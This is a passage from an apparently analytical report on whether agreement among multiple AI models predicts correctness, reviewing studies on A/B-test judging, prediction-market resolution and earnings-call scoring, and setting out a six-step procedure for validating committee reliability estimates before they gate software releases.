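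Changing the model did not remove the problem. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.74) than either agreed with the outcomes (about 0.2). Fifteen human specialists showed the same pattern on 50 tests, with an average kappa of 0.53 between them and −0.03 against the outcomes. Dooskin attributes this to beliefs that people and models share about what makes a good page.

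Dooskin uses the formula for overlapping evidence to estimate that 16 votes from one model were equivalent to about two independent votes. This low number is a concern because the votes agreed with one another but only weakly with the outcomes. It would not by itself show that a panel is unreliable, since votes that are always right are also perfectly correlated.

Consistent errors are common on hard questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, models behaved consistently in 61 cases on hard questions and were wrong in 52 of them. A high error rate is expected because the paper defines hard questions as those the models usually got wrong. Still, a committee that treated consistency as proof of correctness would have acted on the answers in all 61 cases.

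Recorded outcomes can be wrong too. Dooskin recalculated the statistics and found that 148 of 336 recorded winners (44%) came from tests without a statistically significant difference. Kappa was 0.11 on the significant tests and 0.14 on all tests. Dooskin takes this as a sign that the model shares the assumptions of the people who named winners in the non-significant tests. The gap is small compared with its uncertainty, but it is sensible to report results on reliable outcomes separately. In the release record, a rollback ordered because of an unrelated outage would be similarly unreliable.

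### Unanimous answers from incomplete evidence

Prediction markets pay out according to whether an event happened, so someone has to decide whether it did. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) had three models rule on 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi and compared their rulings with Kalshi's own. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 nano in its methods and GPT-4o in its results tables. All three read the same set of up to ten web search results, then voted yes or no without seeing one another's answers.

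| Vote | Average stated confidence | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Upper half | 563 | 97.9% |
| 3–0 | Lower half | 415 | 75.4% |
| 3–0 | All | 978 | 88.3% |
| 2–1 | Upper half | 46 | 56.5% |
| 2–1 | Lower half | 165 | 58.2% |
| 2–1 | All | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota proposes sending 2–1 votes to a human and accepting 3–0 votes, or only the confident 3–0 votes if the operator wants higher accuracy. Split votes deserve review because they were right only slightly more than half the time. But sending all of them to a perfect reviewer would correct only 89 of the committee's 203 wrong rulings, because the other 114 were unanimous.

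Stated confidence worked much better here than in many of the earlier experiments. The less confident half contained 102 of the 114 unanimous mistakes. Among split votes, confidence made almost no difference.

Some unanimous mistakes began with a search that missed the relevant evidence. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the search returned ten sources that listed other hosts and did not mention him, so all three models answered no. Another asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. The search found only forecasts published in 2023 and 2024, and all three models took the lack of any record of the index passing that level as evidence that it had not.

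Additional agents reading the same search results would probably have joined the majority. The instructions required a yes or a no, so the agents could not report that the evidence was insufficient. Kota suggests adding abstention as a third answer, which could turn some of these 3–0 votes into visible warnings.

Kota gives examples of retrieval failures but does not count them. However, the results by subject suggest that unanimous answers are less reliable where searches find less. Kota notes that cryptocurrency questions often depend on an exact price at an exact time, which general web searches rarely return. The models split on 11 of 59 cryptocurrency questions and the majority was wrong on 22, so at least 11 of the 48 unanimous answers (23%) were wrong. In sports, where results are easy to find, the majority was wrong on 23 of 269 questions, so at most 10% of the 234 unanimous answers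 were wrong. Accepting every 3–0 vote is therefore more than twice as risky for cryptocurrency as for sports.

### Disagreement that predicted nothing

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested whether disagreement between models about a text predicts disagreement between people. The texts were managers' answers to financial analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls held by large US companies in 2024. Seven small or older models scored the answers on 13 measures, such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a DeepSeek chat model. The researchers put each model's scores on a common scale and measured how far the models differed on each call.

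They then checked whether this dispersion predicted any of five outcomes:

- how much analysts' forecasts for the next quarter differed from one another;
- how far those forecasts were from the actual earnings;
- the gap between the buying and selling prices of the shares;
- the volume of trading;
- the variance of the shares' returns.

The last three cover the two days of the announcement. After adjustments for company size, the earnings surprise, earlier disagreement among analysts and other factors, dispersion had no statistically significant relation to any of the five. Three of the five estimates were in the opposite direction from expected.

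A likely reason is that much of the dispersion came from the models rather than the calls. When managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed tariffs, GPT-4o-mini scored political risk at 0.75 and Qwen scored it at 0.00. Both mentioned the tariffs in their explanations but applied different definitions of risk. On average, only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on.

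Precise instructions did not fix this. For one measure, the researchers told the models to count specific items, such as dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. The models agreed less on this measure than on any other, partly because they misjudged the length of the text. Their word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. Substituting the true count raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. A committee's operator should therefore use a program for any counting before measuring how much the agents disagree.

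In a later check on 250 of the calls, the correlation on this measure was 0.61 for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, up from 0.37 for the older OpenAI and Google models. Boustanifar and Mansouri did not repeat the test against market outcomes with the newer models.

The study doesn't show whether dispersion predicts mistakes, because its outcomes measure disagreement among analysts and investors, not whether a score was right. Averaging the 13 measures may also have hidden an effect of one or two of them. An outcome is a fair test of a committee only if it measures what the committee was asked to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models disagreed more about texts that divided people, but those people were coding the same texts as the models, whereas investors react to much more than the wording of a call.

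### A validation procedure

Before letting a reliability estimate decide which releases ship, an operator can check it in six steps.

A test should start with a difficulty baseline that predicts mistakes using only what the operator knew before the agents ran, such as the size of the change and the type of release. The committee's signals should improve on that baseline. The baseline should also include the simplest fixed rule, such as always approving, because Dooskin's 75.8% is less impressive when compared with always choosing B.

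The committee's average accuracy is not enough to estimate how often its members will agree on a wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that the most common answer in repeated samples was wrong on 42% to 60% of hard science questions. A calculation that assumed the same average accuracy for every question predicted at most 0.6% in three of four experiments, while one that used each question's own difficulty predicted 29% to 46%. An operator who relied on average accuracy would attribute nearly all of the wrong agreement to copying or shared misconceptions, when the difficulty of individual questions explained much of it.

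The next step is to split the record by time, with older cases for fitting and newer ones for testing. A random split puts cases from the same weeks, with the same models and software, in both sets, which hides the effect of later changes. For each test case, the estimator must use only the outcomes that had arrived by that case's date. When iPulse AI issued its last batch of forecasts, only one outcome from the earlier batches was available, so an estimator fitted to all four batches could not have existed then.

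Under the thirty-day test, the operator learns of a release's failure as soon as it happens but must wait thirty days to confirm a success. If the operator fitted the estimator to every release with a known outcome, the only releases from the last month in the data would be failures. It is safer to leave out every release less than thirty days old. Related cases should also stay on the same side of the split. Kota's 1,189 questions came from only 703 markets, so a random split would often put two questions about one market on opposite sides.

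Evaluators should set the threshold, the rule for combining votes and the number of cases needed for a verdict before looking at the test cases. Kota's figure of 97.9% comes from dividing the questions at their own median confidence. Had Kota fixed that threshold in advance, 12 mistakes in 563 rulings would support an upper limit of about 3.4% on the error rate, under the usual assumption that the cases are independent and similar. Since the threshold came from the same data, it needs to be tested on new cases. The planned number of cases should refer to the rarer outcome. If nearly all releases are sound, a hundred of them may include too few bad ones to show whether the committee can recognize one, just as two A wins were too few to test Dooskin's panel.

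The next step is to remove one signal at a time, refit the estimator and compare the results on the test cases. This shows whether a signal adds enough to justify collecting it, which can't be judged from how well the signal performs on its own. AUROC and calibration error are useful measures, but the consequences of the resulting decisions matter most. If two signals overlap, as margin and spread do, removing either one may make little difference, so the operator should also try removing both. The operator can also compare the committee with its best single model. Kota's best single model was right on 82.4% of questions and the majority vote on 82.9%, so the committee's main value was in showing which rulings needed a human.

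Nothing else should change during such a comparison. Kota also had the three models debate the questions, and accuracy fell by nearly seven points, to 76.1%. Most of the loss was already present before the models saw one another's answers, perhaps because the first-round prompts were different. Kota attributes the fall to confident models persuading the others of wrong answers, but the debate changed only 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so it can't explain the fall.

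An operator can test the estimate by planting shared errors. A committee's ordinary record contains few known examples of these errors, because nobody has much reason to investigate a unanimous decision. The operator could take 100 past releases with known outcomes and give every agent the same outdated test report for 50 of them, leaving the other 50 unchanged. A good reliability estimate should drop for the altered releases and stay about the same for the rest. Removing the one document that contains the decisive fact would test for retrieval failures like Kota's.

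These tests measure how often the estimator catches a fault, but the operator must find out separately how common the fault is. If 4% of real releases have a shared error and the estimator misses the error in three-quarters of those, 3% of all releases have an undetected one.

Finally, the evaluation should include outcomes for a random sample of deferred cases. None of the four studies had to do this, because the markets settled and the prices moved whatever the agents decided. But a release that the committee defers may never ship, or an engineer may repair it first. In either case, nobody learns whether the original decision was right. Rejected releases also lack outcomes, even when the committee acts on the rejection.

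Without outcomes from deferred releases that were shipped anyway, the operator can't tell whether the threshold is too strict, and will refit the estimator only to the kind of case it already accepts. These releases have to be chosen at random because reviewers would otherwise ship the ones that look safest, which would make deferred releases as a whole seem safer than they are.

Suppose the committee acts on 60 of the next 100 releases and defers 40 that it voted to approve. The operator picks ten of the 40 at random and ships them unchanged to a small group of users, with an engineer watching. If eight succeed, the estimated success rate for all 40 is 80%, with each sampled release representing four. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so the operator would need to combine several samples before moving the threshold. Where even a limited failure would do too much harm, engineers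 who have not seen the votes can investigate the sampled releases instead, although this provides their judgement rather than an observed outcome.
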